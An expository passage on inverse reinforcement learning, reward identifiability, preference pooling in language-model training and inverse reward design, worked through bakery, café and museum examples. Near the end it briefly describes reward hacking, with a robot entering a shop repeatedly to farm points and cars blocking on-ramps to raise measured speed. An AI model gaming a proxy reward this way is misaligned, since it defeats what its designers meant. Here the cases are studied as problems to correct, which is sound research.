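All of this assumes the observer knows the temperature, λ. If they don't, turning left 73.1 per cent of the time fits a reward difference of 1 with λ = 1 as well as it fits a difference of 10 with λ = 10. van der Laan and colleagues state that the reward's scale and the temperature can't be identified separately. They follow the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1, which measures rewards in units of the person's noise.

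This may be good enough for comparing one person's choices. If the log-odds are 1 at one junction and 2 at another, and the person is equally noisy at both, the second choice matters twice as much to them. Comparing people is harder. Suppose Ann turns left on 73 per cent of mornings and Ben on 95 per cent. Ben's log-odds are about three times Ann's, but he may care no more than she does about turning left and just be a third as noisy.

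Even with λ known, inferring the strength of the preference depends on the assumption that people make mistakes less often when they would lose more reward. Someone who slips on 26.9 per cent of mornings, whatever is at stake, also turns left 73.1 per cent of the time, but we can't infer from that frequency how much they like the bakery. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the Gumbel assumption is restrictive. It is attractive mainly because it gives simple formulas, while normally distributed shocks would require a lot of computation.

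They say the same of the assumption that the shocks are independent from one period to the next. If a friend works at the café for one winter, the person has the same reason to turn right every day. An observer who watched only that winter would conclude that the person prefers the café.

An observer can't tell from the policy that the softmax assumption is wrong. Cao and colleagues proved that every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is the softmax policy of some reward function. So the observer can fit a reward function even to the person who slips at a fixed rate, and in that function turning left is worth exactly 1 more than turning right.

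## Which further observations would pin the reward down?

A softmax policy determines a reward over states and actions only up to potential shaping. Observing more choices in the same environment, such as more mornings at the same junction, won't narrow it down further, but observing choices after the environment changes might.

Suppose the council reroutes the right-hand road so that it leads straight home. Someone with the original reward gets 1 for turning left and nothing else. Someone with the shaped reward also gets 4.5 for turning right and −5 for walking home from the café. On the old map, both turned left on 73.1 per cent of mornings. On the new map, the person with the original reward still does. For the person with the shaped reward, a right turn is now worth 4.5 because it no longer leads to the walk home from the café. That person turns left on only 1/(1 + e^3.5) = 2.9 per cent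 of mornings.

The earlier result that shaping never changes optimal behaviour on any map does not apply here, because the person gets the 4.5 for turning right, wherever the road leads. If they got it for arriving at the café, they would lose it when the road moved, and the two people would behave alike on the new map too. The observer therefore has to assume that the reward is for the action, not its result.

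Changing the discount factor distinguishes the two rewards under either assumption. With γ = 0.5, turning right is worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 under the shaped reward, so the person turns left on 26.9 per cent of mornings. Under the original reward, the person still turns left on 73.1 per cent of mornings.

### Two environments, one reward

Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. In the last section, we wrote the reward in terms of the policy and an unknown value function V. If two softmax choosers have the same reward but different maps or discount factors, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action:

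λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

The only unknowns here are V₁ and V₂, which contain 2|S| numbers, and the observer has |S||A| equations for finding them. If the environments differ enough, either no single reward fits both people, or the equations determine one of the value functions up to a constant, and therefore the reward up to a constant. If the environments are too similar, rewards that differ by more than a constant can still fit both people.

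*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether the observations are enough. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients of the unknown values has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of equations that don't follow from the others.

For example, two people might be on a street with only a bakery and a café, where each can stay or cross over at every step. One has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5.

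| Action | V₁(bakery) | V₁(café) | V₂(bakery) | V₂(café) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the bakery | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stay at the café | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cross to the café | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Cross to the bakery | −0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two, so one row is redundant and the rank is 3. This equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the two people's choices identify the reward. If both people had a discount factor of 0.9, the rank would be 2 and the second person's choices would add no information.

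Our rerouted junction fails the test. It has four places, so the rank would have to be 7, but a person can take only five different steps, which give at most five independent equations. On the new map, the log-odds of turning left fall from 1 to −3.5 for the person with the shaped reward. Dividing the drop of 4.5 by 0.9 shows that they value walking home from the café 5 less than a step spent at home. The observer still can't tell whether this person likes turning left or likes the walk home from the bakery. A second discount factor would settle that, because it changes how much the later walk counts.

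Rolland and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated environments, each with 18 states and five actions, and all of them reached the required rank of 35. But realistic environments often contain something the person can't influence, such as the weather, and then no number of people or maps is enough. Someone who loves sunshine and someone who hates it will make the same turns, because neither can change the weather. In a simulated model of a firm's investment, where productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, the rank was 552, but identification required 799.

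Even when the environments satisfy the condition, they may be too similar to be useful. On our street, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 satisfy it, but small errors in the estimated choice probabilities would cause large errors in the inferred reward.

I think the hardest condition to meet with people is that the reward must be the same in both environments. It is easy to find a patient person and an impatient one, but the observer also has to know both discount factors and have a reason to believe that the two people want the same things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose environment changes over time, as it does in economics. A new tax or a closed road can serve as the second environment, as long as the person's goals stay the same.

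### When one environment is enough

Observing choices made under a deadline can replace observing choices in a second environment. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study softmax choosers who have a fixed number of steps, on maps where the result of each action is certain. They assume that the reward for a step doesn't depend on when it happens.

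Consider a person on a short holiday. From home, they can stay in, walk to the bakery or walk to the café, and after visiting a shop they have to walk home. The holiday lasts three steps, and we set the discount factor and the temperature to 1. The probability of each path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can work out differences between totals from how often the person takes each path. These five paths are enough:

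- stay, stay, stay
- stay, stay, bakery
- stay, stay, café
- stay, bakery, home
- stay, café, home

The second path differs from the first only in replacing a step at home with a walk to the bakery, so comparing them gives the value of that walk relative to staying home. Comparing the fourth with the second gives the value of the walk back. Making the same comparisons for the café then determines all five rewards up to a constant.

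The deadline helps because a walk to the bakery on the last step of the holiday doesn't commit the person to walking back, whereas an earlier walk does.

If the person can't stay in, the method fails however long the holiday is, because every path alternates between going out and coming home. Adding 1 to each outward walk and subtracting 1 from each walk home changes the total of every path by the same amount, so nobody could detect the change from the person's choices.

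Kim and colleagues prove a general version using a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to any pair that can follow it. If every point can be reached from every other, the rewards are identifiable for some number of steps exactly when the graph is *aperiodic*, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. A single action that leaves the person in the same state is enough to make such a graph aperiodic. For a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences, they recommend a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

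This can fail when outcomes are random. If every action led to a random place, the mouse would have no reason to prefer any action, however much it liked the cheese. Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes, but their simplest version requires each state to have at least as many sufficiently different actions as there are places the chooser might end up.

In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) give a polynomial-time test for identifiability that also works when outcomes are uncertain. They applied it to a five-by-five grid in which each move succeeded with probability 0.9. With 15 steps, the reward was identifiable up to a constant, but not when they removed the option of staying in the same cell.

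Standing still is rarely a problem for people, but the observer also has to know when the person thinks the task will end and how much they care about where they end up. Someone on the last day of a holiday may avoid a long walk because they have a train to catch. An observer who assumes that nothing matters after the last step will conclude that they dislike walking.

### Assuming that the reward is simple

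The observer can also rule out some rewards in advance. As we saw, if rewards depend only on the state, one softmax policy may be enough, though at our junction it leaves the reward at home undetermined. Rolland and colleagues note that one policy is enough only if the map meets the same condition needed to identify a general reward from two discount factors.

Another option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the only feature at the junction is the smell of bread, with one unit on the left turn and none anywhere else. Log-odds of 1 then mean that the weight is exactly 1. This assumption also removes the unknown constant, because no weight on bread can add the same amount to every step. In the investment model, where the general reward was unidentifiable, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward exactly once they assumed that it depended on sales,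 capital and investment. The method relies on having the right list of features. If the person turns left to avoid somebody on the right, an observer who considers only bread will wrongly attribute the choice to it.

A third assumption allows for goals that change over time. If the reward can be different at every step, some sequence of rewards fits any softmax policy. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the sequence with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending each stretch for as long as one reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that this minimises the number of changes. They also give a method for seeking rewards built from as few features as possible, without being told what the features are.

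This assumption seems sensible for someone who changes jobs once and then wants different things. It works less well for someone whose tastes change with their mood, because the algorithm will explain as many of those changes as it can with a constant reward.

The same mistake is possible when the observer compares two environments. Suppose the person at the junction had the original reward until the week the council moved the road, when a friend started busking on the right-hand corner and made turning right worth 4.5. The person now turns left on 2.9 per cent of mornings. An observer who assumes stable goals will conclude that the person hates walking home from the café. Some stable reward fits any pair of frequencies at this junction, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data. In environments with more actions, the observer has more equations than unknowns, so a change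 of goals may leave no stable reward that fits, which would at least show that something is wrong.

### An observer who designs the environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines how much an observer could learn by choosing the environments. It starts with an observer who can set the probability that each action leads to each state. It assumes that the person chooses perfectly and that the reward depends only on the state. In each experiment, the observer sees what the person would do in every state.

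The observer first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states, and in each pair the person can stay where they are or switch to the other state. The person's choice shows which state in each pair is better, and one experiment can test all the pairs at once. Each round halves the number of candidates.

The observer then places the remaining states between the worst and best states by the same halving method as in the bakery and café lotteries. In each state, the person can stay or take a gamble between the worst state and the best, and one experiment can test a different gamble in every state.

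The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error in a state's reward when the worst state is set to 0 and the best to 1. By my count, ten states and an error of 0.01 require 14 experiments: four to find the best state, four to find the worst and six rounds of gambles. A thousand states with the same error require 26. The observer still doesn't learn the scale of the original reward.

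Amin and Singh say this much control is unrealistic to expect. They also consider an observer who can only choose from a fixed set of environments, such as mazes with different walls. A program picks the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, whatever the person does in it. If the best possible plan uses n experiments, the program needs at most n ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of what that plan guarantees, where V bounds the volume of possible rewards.

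An observer who sees someone walk to one square can't tell whether they also like another. Adding walls that put the first square 11 steps away and the second only four can show which one they prefer when distance matters. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with rewards of up to 10, even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one state.

Some environments narrow down the reward further than others, even with unlimited data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features but different layouts. Teaching in the first grid rules out every reward that teaching in the second rules out, as well as some that the second leaves possible.

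An experimenter can move the walls in a mouse's maze. Making similar changes to a person's town would be expensive and usually unethical, and people might behave differently if they noticed. It is much easier to describe two outcomes to a person and ask which one they prefer.

### Asking for comparisons

Developers of language models do this on a large scale. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard method. People see a prompt and two responses and say which they prefer. The developers fit a reward function to these preferences, then train the model to produce responses that score highly.

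The fit usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is softmax choice between two options. The probability of preferring response A to response B is

1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

With enough comparisons, the observer learns the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt, measured in units of the noise in people's choices. If people never compare responses to different prompts, the rewards for each prompt include their own unknown constant, so the observer can't tell whether a good poem is worth more than a good recipe. These constants don't affect the choice among poems written for the same prompt.

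Likewise, comparing whole walks from the junction identifies only the differences between their totals, because shaping cancels.

Unlike the softmax model for a single policy, the Bradley–Terry model can be tested against the data. If people prefer A to B 73.1 per cent of the time and B to C equally often, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88.1 per cent of the time. Real answers can even form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, because people may pay attention to different qualities in different comparisons.

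People can make comparisons much more easily than they can live in several environments. The observer still has to assume that people understand what they are comparing and want what they say they prefer.

### What happens when we pool people

Developers usually combine comparisons from many people and fit one reward to them. Suppose 60 people rank the bakery above the library and the library above the café, while 40 rank the library first, the café second and the bakery last. Everyone answers every comparison according to their own ranking. Here is the best Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled answers.

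| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery or library | 60% | 42.4% |
| Bakery or café | 60% | 77.6% |
| Library or café | 100% | 82.4% |

The fitted reward is highest for the library, although a majority prefers the bakery to each of the other places. This follows from a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves again in a simpler form. With unlimited data on every pair, the fitted rewards rank the options by their *Borda counts*. To get an option's Borda count, take the share of people who prefer it to each alternative and add up these shares. The library scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and the bakery 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

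*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this favours options with broad support and can pass over an option that would win every head-to-head vote. Whether that is a fault depends on what the reward is for. The library may well be the better place to take all 100 people. But favouring broad support is a decision about how to weigh people against each other, and the developers made it by choosing a formula for noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result a hidden social welfare function and adds that it can give people a reason to misreport their preferences.

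The fitted reward is not an average of people's rewards either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards and the developers average the resulting probabilities. Suppose one person values A 10 more than B, and three people value B 1 more than A. If their units are comparable, the average reward is 1.75 higher for A. But the pooled probability of choosing A is 45.2 per cent, so the fitted reward is higher for B. This happens because once someone almost always chooses A, valuing it even more barely changes the probability.

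Pooling also hides why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider anonymous answers that split 50–50. Everyone might be choosing at random between two options they find close. Half might firmly prefer one option and half the other. Or nobody might have a preference, but the form forced them to pick. The data are the same in all three cases, but the right response differs. A developer might collect more answers in the first case, build two versions of the product in the second and stop asking in the third.

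Asking the same person the same question twice helps, because people with firm preferences repeat their answer, while people who choose at random contradict themselves half the time. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement between people as the variance of their average answers, and show that it is twice the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. Adding a "no preference" button identifies people who would otherwise have to pick an option without preferring it. The observer needs both the repeated question and the button to tell all three cases apart. The proof assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's tastes, so somebody who remembers their first answer and wants to look consistent will seem to have a firm preference.

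With three or more options, even the spread of rankings can be impossible to recover from pairwise choices. If half the people rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six rankings are equally common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers can't identify the different types of people in a mixed group, and that the observer needs rankings of at least three responses. In this example, asking people to rank all three options would distinguish the two cases, because nobody puts B first in the first case.

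The alternative is to estimate a separate reward for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether one model, after learning from many people, can infer a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, so a few comparisons may reveal much about that reward. But if someone cares about something the features leave out, more comparisons won't reveal it.

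## What does a reward function that someone wrote reveal about the one they meant?

People could skip the comparisons and write down a reward function themselves, as engineers regularly do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the numbers in such a function as evidence of what the designer meant, though taking them literally would be simpler. A designer usually has particular situations in mind and adjusts the reward until the machine behaves well in those, so the numbers may reveal little about what the designer wants in other situations.

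In inverse reward design (IRD), the reward the designer wrote is the *proxy reward*, the one they meant is the *true reward*, and the environment they wrote the proxy for is the *training environment*. The observer can be the machine itself, which then has to determine how much to rely on the proxy reward.

### The designer as a chooser

IRD applies softmax choice to the act of writing a reward. The options are all the proxies the designer could have written, and the value of each is the true return of the behaviour it produces in training:

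P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in training).

The number β is one divided by the temperature λ, so a higher β means a more skilled designer.

To reverse this with Bayes' rule, the observer gives each candidate reward r a prior probability P(r) and computes

P(r | proxy) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × return of the observed proxy's behaviour under r) / Z(r).

Z(r) is the *normalising constant*, the sum of exp(β × return under r) over every proxy the designer could have written.

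Suppose a designer programs an errand robot for a town with only a bakery and a café, and writes "bakery 1, café 0". The robot makes one trip, to whichever place has the higher number. Half of the proxies the designer could have written would have sent it to the café. If the true rewards are b and c, the designer writes a proxy that favours the bakery with probability

exp(βb) / (exp(βb) + exp(βc)).

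Let b and c each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely at first, and let β = 2. The designer then writes this proxy with probability 0.88 if they prefer the bakery, 0.5 if they are indifferent and 0.12 if they prefer the café. After reading the proxy, the observer assigns probabilities of 44, 50 and 6 per cent to these three possibilities.

### A museum the designer never considered

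Now somebody sends the robot to a town that also has a museum, with true reward m. The formula contains b and c but not m, because no proxy could have sent the robot to a museum in the first town. The designer would have written "bakery 1, café 0" with the same probability whatever m was, so the posterior on m equals the prior. (This assumes that the prior treats the three values as independent. If people who like bakeries also tend to like museums, the proxy is indirect evidence about the museum.)

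A robot that takes the proxy literally might treat the museum as worth 0 because nobody mentioned it. It would then cut through the museum if that were the quickest way to the bakery.

The same proxy would be much stronger evidence if the designer had written it for the second town. Suppose the observer thinks the museum is probably worth 2, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −10 because the robot would damage the exhibits. A designer who knew about the museum and thought it was worth 2 would probably have sent the robot there. If equally many proxies lead to each of the three places, reading "bakery 1, café 0, museum 0" raises the observer's probability of −10 from 10 to 46 per cent.

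*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. An observer who believed this would have no reason to interpret the proxy differently in the two cases.

### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

Our robot can do only two things in the first town, so Z is easy to compute. In a larger environment there may be infinitely many possible proxies, and the observer has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what it would make the robot do. The observer also needs a separate Z for every candidate reward.

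The observer needs Z because it measures how good the alternatives would have been. If the bakery and the café are both worth 1, a trip to either has a high return, so the designer had no reason to favour one over the other. Without Z, the observer would consider this case as likely as a real preference for the bakery.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample and adds a term for the best behaviour under r. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the extra term helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials often makes up most of the total. The observer has to solve the planning problem only once for each sampled proxy.

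The second approximation adds up over the robot's possible paths instead of over proxies. It amounts to running the proxy in the training environment, pretending that the designer demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times, and applying inverse reinforcement learning. The more skilled the observer thinks the designer is, the more demonstrations they pretend to have seen. In our town it comes close to the exact answer:

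| True rewards (bakery, café) | Prior | Exact posterior | Without Z | Pretended demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 25% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| 1, 1 | 25% | 25.0% | 44.0% | 22.6% |
| 0, 0 | 25% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 22.6% |
| 0, 1 | 25% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.5% |

### What a proxy can identify

The formula depends on the proxy only through the behaviour it produces in training, so two proxies that produce the same training behaviour lead to the same posterior. "Bakery 1, café 0" and "bakery 1, café −1,000" both send the robot to the bakery, so they give the same evidence about what the designer meant.

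Suppose a designer writes "bakery 1, café 0, museum −50" for a town without a museum. Inverse reward design (IRD) ignores the −50, even if the designer added it as a deliberate warning. IRD assumes that designers care only about training behaviour, which the −50 doesn't affect.

Suppose an observer who knows β could see proxies from an unlimited number of designers who all want the same thing. As with other softmax choices, the observer could learn the exact differences in true return between the behaviours the proxies produce, here b − c. They still couldn't learn m, the overall level of the rewards or, when every trip starts in the same place, any potential shaping.

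In practice, the observer usually has one proxy from one designer. If the designer is perfect, that proxy shows only that no other available proxy would have produced better behaviour in training. In the bakery and café example, this means b ≥ c, which the observer could also infer from a perfect chooser's left turn.

### Acting on what remains unknown

Knowing that the museum's reward is uncertain does little to protect a robot that maximises expected reward. With the numbers above, the museum is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 on average and the bakery 0.69, so the robot goes to the museum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

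This requires a reference point, because the observer can't learn the overall level of the rewards. Two sampled rewards may differ by a constant that has nothing to do with what the designer wants, and that constant can decide which one counts as the worst. The remedy is to pick something and set its value to 0 in every sampled reward. Here is the worst case for each place, without a reference point and with two different ones.

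| Destination | No reference point | Compared with the bakery | Compared with the museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Café | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Museum | −10 | −11 | 0 |

The cautious choice is the bakery if the bakery is the reference point, and the museum if the museum is, even though the museum is the only place the observer knows nothing about. Dylan Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely because of this problem. He concluded that the designer has to specify what the robot should do when it is uncertain, since the robot can't work that out from the uncertainty itself.

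The researchers tested the method in *Lavaland*, a grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps also contained 5 per cent lava, which the designer had not considered. They compared how often the robot entered lava when it used each approximation of IRD and when it followed the proxy literally.

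The experiment had four versions. In the first, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had never given it a meaningful value. In the second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The last two were harder because the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer scored the target 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In the third version, the researchers fitted these scores directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the fourth, a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

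IRD with worst-case planning kept the robot out of lava more reliably than taking the written reward function literally did. It worked about as well with the 50 raw numbers as with ready-made terrain labels, but every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier often labelled at least one lava square as a target, and IRD's only information about the terrain came from the classifier's output.

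In a preliminary comparison, the robot avoided lava more often when it took the worst case separately at each step than when it took one worst case for the whole path. With a separate worst case at each step, a single sampled reward doesn't have to assign a low value to every kind of terrain at once. The best reference point was the robot's average experience in training, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

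These experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from the inference, because they didn't include a robot that simply avoided unfamiliar squares, which might have done as well. Caution also has a drawback, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge: the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. In our example, it gives up a museum that is probably the best place in town.

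### Asking the designer for more

The designer can provide more evidence by writing a separate proxy for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) assumes that these proxies are independent given the true reward, so the observer can multiply their likelihoods. A second proxy, for a town with a café and a museum, would bring m into the formula.

Hadfield-Menell reports two experiments on this with people recruited online, who saw the path a robot should take and adjusted sliders until the robot took it. Thirty people worked on maps like Lavaland, and 60 worked on a robot arm moving around a person, a vase and a table. In both studies, writing a separate proxy for each environment was faster than finding a single proxy that worked in all of them, and the reward inferred from the separate proxies performed better in new environments. Participants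 in the map study rated writing separate proxies 5.49 out of 7 for speed and ease, compared with 2.35 for finding a single proxy. Because participants were copying a given path, the studies don't show how well people can write rewards for things they want themselves.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, have the observer choose which proxies to offer. In their example, Alice programs a flight-booking assistant to penalise high prices and stopovers, and it picks the right flight in training. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one. IRD can't recover her dislike of them, since it learns only which flight she thinks is best. So the observer offers her two proxies that wouldn't pick the best flight, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the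 observer learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

This works for the same reason that choices from pairs reveal a whole ranking. A perfect designer who picks one proxy from a set of ten can give only ten different answers, but one who compares the proxies in pairs can reveal which of the 3,628,800 possible orderings is theirs.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They asked 20 questions per experiment and measured how well a robot using the average inferred reward did in 100 new environments. Large sets of proxies were more informative at first. But after as few as five questions, small random sets led to better results than offering every proxy each time, and sets chosen to be informative did better still.

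The designers in these experiments were simulations that made exactly the kind of errors the observer assumed. The researchers also point out a more basic limit, which is that no question about training behaviour can reveal the weight of a feature that never occurs in training. Our designer can't express a view on the museum by choosing among trips to the bakery and the café, whereas Alice could learn to penalise overnight flights because some were on offer.

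To fix this, the observer has to change the environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) proposes a program that searches for the environment where the designer's next proxy would be most informative. The designer then writes a proxy that works there. In a simplified driving task, the program tended to find unusual situations where the current reward failed, and it improved the car's behaviour in new situations faster. It can only suggest situations that its simulator can produce, so someone still has to think of including museums in the simulator.

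More recently, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps a region of possible feature weights instead of a posterior and narrows it by asking people which outcomes they prefer. This is simpler, but if every weight setting that conflicts with an answer is discarded, one wrong answer can permanently remove the true weights.

### Other actions as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea behind IRD to many other kinds of evidence. They treat each kind as a choice from a set of options, and link every option to something the robot would do. They again model the choice as softmax, with each option valued by the reward of the linked behavior.

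| What the person does | Options | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | Take that route |
| Compares two routes | The two routes | Take the chosen one |
| Writes a reward | Every proxy they could have written | Follow that proxy in training |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stop where it is or carry on |

The person may never consciously consider these options, and the observer must guess them and may be wrong. But once all kinds of evidence have the same form, the observer can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods, provided they are independent given the reward.

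Suppose the robot sets off for the museum and the designer switches it off. Let stopping be worth 0 and β be 2 again. The designer would press the switch with probability 1.8 per cent if the museum were worth 2, and almost certainly if it were worth −10. The probability that the museum is worth −10 therefore rises from 10 to 86 per cent, so we learn far more about the museum from one press of the switch than we did from the proxy.

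Jeon and colleagues also let the observer decide which kind of evidence to ask for. In their tests, demonstrations were most useful early and comparisons later. Mindermann and colleagues found the same pattern with large and small sets of proxies. A choice from many options quickly reveals roughly what someone wants, but only a narrower question can show how they rank the options they didn't choose.

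People also choose which kind of feedback to give. If the designer could have corrected the robot's route but switched the robot off instead, they probably thought the situation was serious. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating the selection of feedback type as a further choice with its own likelihood.

### Designers who make other mistakes

IRD allows for random errors by designers, with worse proxies less likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may err systematically, and there is evidence that they do. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

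In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) object that IRD requires the proxy to produce nearly optimal behaviour, and proxies often don't. One example is a reward for high average speed that leads cars to block motorway on-ramps. People often misjudge how small rewards add up. Suppose our designer wants some bread and gives the robot 1 point each time it enters the bakery. The robot will walk in and out all day, and IRD will count this as evidence that the designer wanted similar behaviour.

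One reply is that a designer who watched the robot do this would change the reward. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell says IRD assumes the designer has already revised the proxy until the training behaviour is good. This answers the objection for designers who test thoroughly and can recognise bad behaviour. It doesn't help if testing is too expensive or if bad behaviour looks fine.

The observer could also assume a lower β, which makes the inference more cautious but treats the designer's mistakes as random. For any β above 0, the bakery proxy still counts in favour of walking in and out.

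Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the proxy and use a different kind of evidence to correct it. People compare what the robot does under the proxy with what it does under a reference policy, such as an older set of rules, and the method learns a correction from their preferences. If people prefer an ordinary shopping trip to walking in and out, the method mainly lowers the reward for going back in and leaves the rest of the proxy unchanged. On a set of tasks where the original proxies led to bad behaviour, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the comparisons provide no direct evidence about a museum that appears on neither trip.

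The designer may also be a program. *RDA* (2026) defines the task for an automated designer, which takes an instruction, such as a text or a video, and searches for the reward for which training produces the behaviour that best matches the instruction. Applying IRD to such a reward would at best recover the program's measure of success. To learn what the person wanted, the observer would also need a model of how people write instructions.

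## How do the three approaches treat the same choice?

Inverse reward design (IRD) and softmax IRL use nearly the same formula, but IRD applies it to a written reward and softmax IRL applies it to an action. Dynamic epistemic logic, by contrast, has no rewards, and its basic update deletes possibilities instead of making them more or less likely. The table compares it with the Bayesian versions of IRL and IRD, in which the observer starts with a probability for every candidate reward function.

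| | DEL | Bayesian IRL | IRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | An event, such as a left turn | Actions in known states | A proxy reward and the environment it was written for |
| Hypotheses | Possible worlds, which can include beliefs about beliefs | Reward functions | True reward functions |
| Link from preference to action | A precondition that the modeller has to supply | Softmax choice of actions, by long-run value | Softmax choice of proxies, by true return in training |
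| Update | Delete or reorder worlds | Bayes' rule | Bayes' rule |
| Success | One answer remains, or the observer eventually settles on the right one | The inferred reward is close to the true one, or leads to good behaviour | The robot behaves well in places the designer never considered |
| What stays undetermined | Which world is actual, among those that allow the same actions | Potential shaping, and the scale if the noise is unknown | The same, plus anything that makes no difference to behaviour in training |

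### One left turn

Suppose the observer has two hypotheses about the person at the junction and thinks them equally likely. Turning left to the bakery is worth either 1 more or 1 less to the person than turning right to the café. The observer also knows that the person believes both shops are open. The person then turns left.

In DEL, there are two worlds, and a left turn has the precondition that left is best. After seeing the person turn left, the observer deletes the world where the café is better and knows that the person prefers the bakery.

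In Bayesian IRL, someone who prefers the bakery turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), where β is again one divided by the temperature. Someone who prefers the café does so with probability 1/(1 + e^β). These two numbers add up to 1, so with equal priors Bayes' rule gives

P(bakery better | left) = 1/(1 + e^(−β)).

This is 73.1 per cent for β = 1, 88.1 per cent for β = 2 and 99.3 per cent for β = 5. As β grows, it tends to 100 per cent, the DEL answer.

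The DEL and Bayesian observers differ most if the person prefers the café and turned left by mistake. The DEL observer has deleted the world in which the person prefers the café. The Bayesian observer can recover, because each further turn multiplies the odds of the shop it leads to by e^β. After nine right turns and one left turn with β = 1, the odds favour the café by e⁸, or about 2,981 to 1. The observer described earlier, who ranked worlds by plausibility, saw nine right turns followed by a left turn and concluded that the nine right turns had been mistakes.

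### The limit of perfectly sharp choice

Suppose that left is worth d more than right under some hypothesis. The probability of a left turn is then 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). As β grows, e^(−βd) shrinks to 0 if d is positive, stays at 1 if d is 0 and grows without limit if d is negative, so the probability of a left turn tends to 1, 1/2 or 0 respectively. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by this probability, so in the limit every hypothesis on which right is better ends up with probability 0, as long as the observer started with at least one hypothesis on which it isn't.

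This matches DEL if the precondition is that left is *at least as good as* right. Jeon and colleagues derive more generally that when β is very large, a choice implies only that no alternative had a higher reward.

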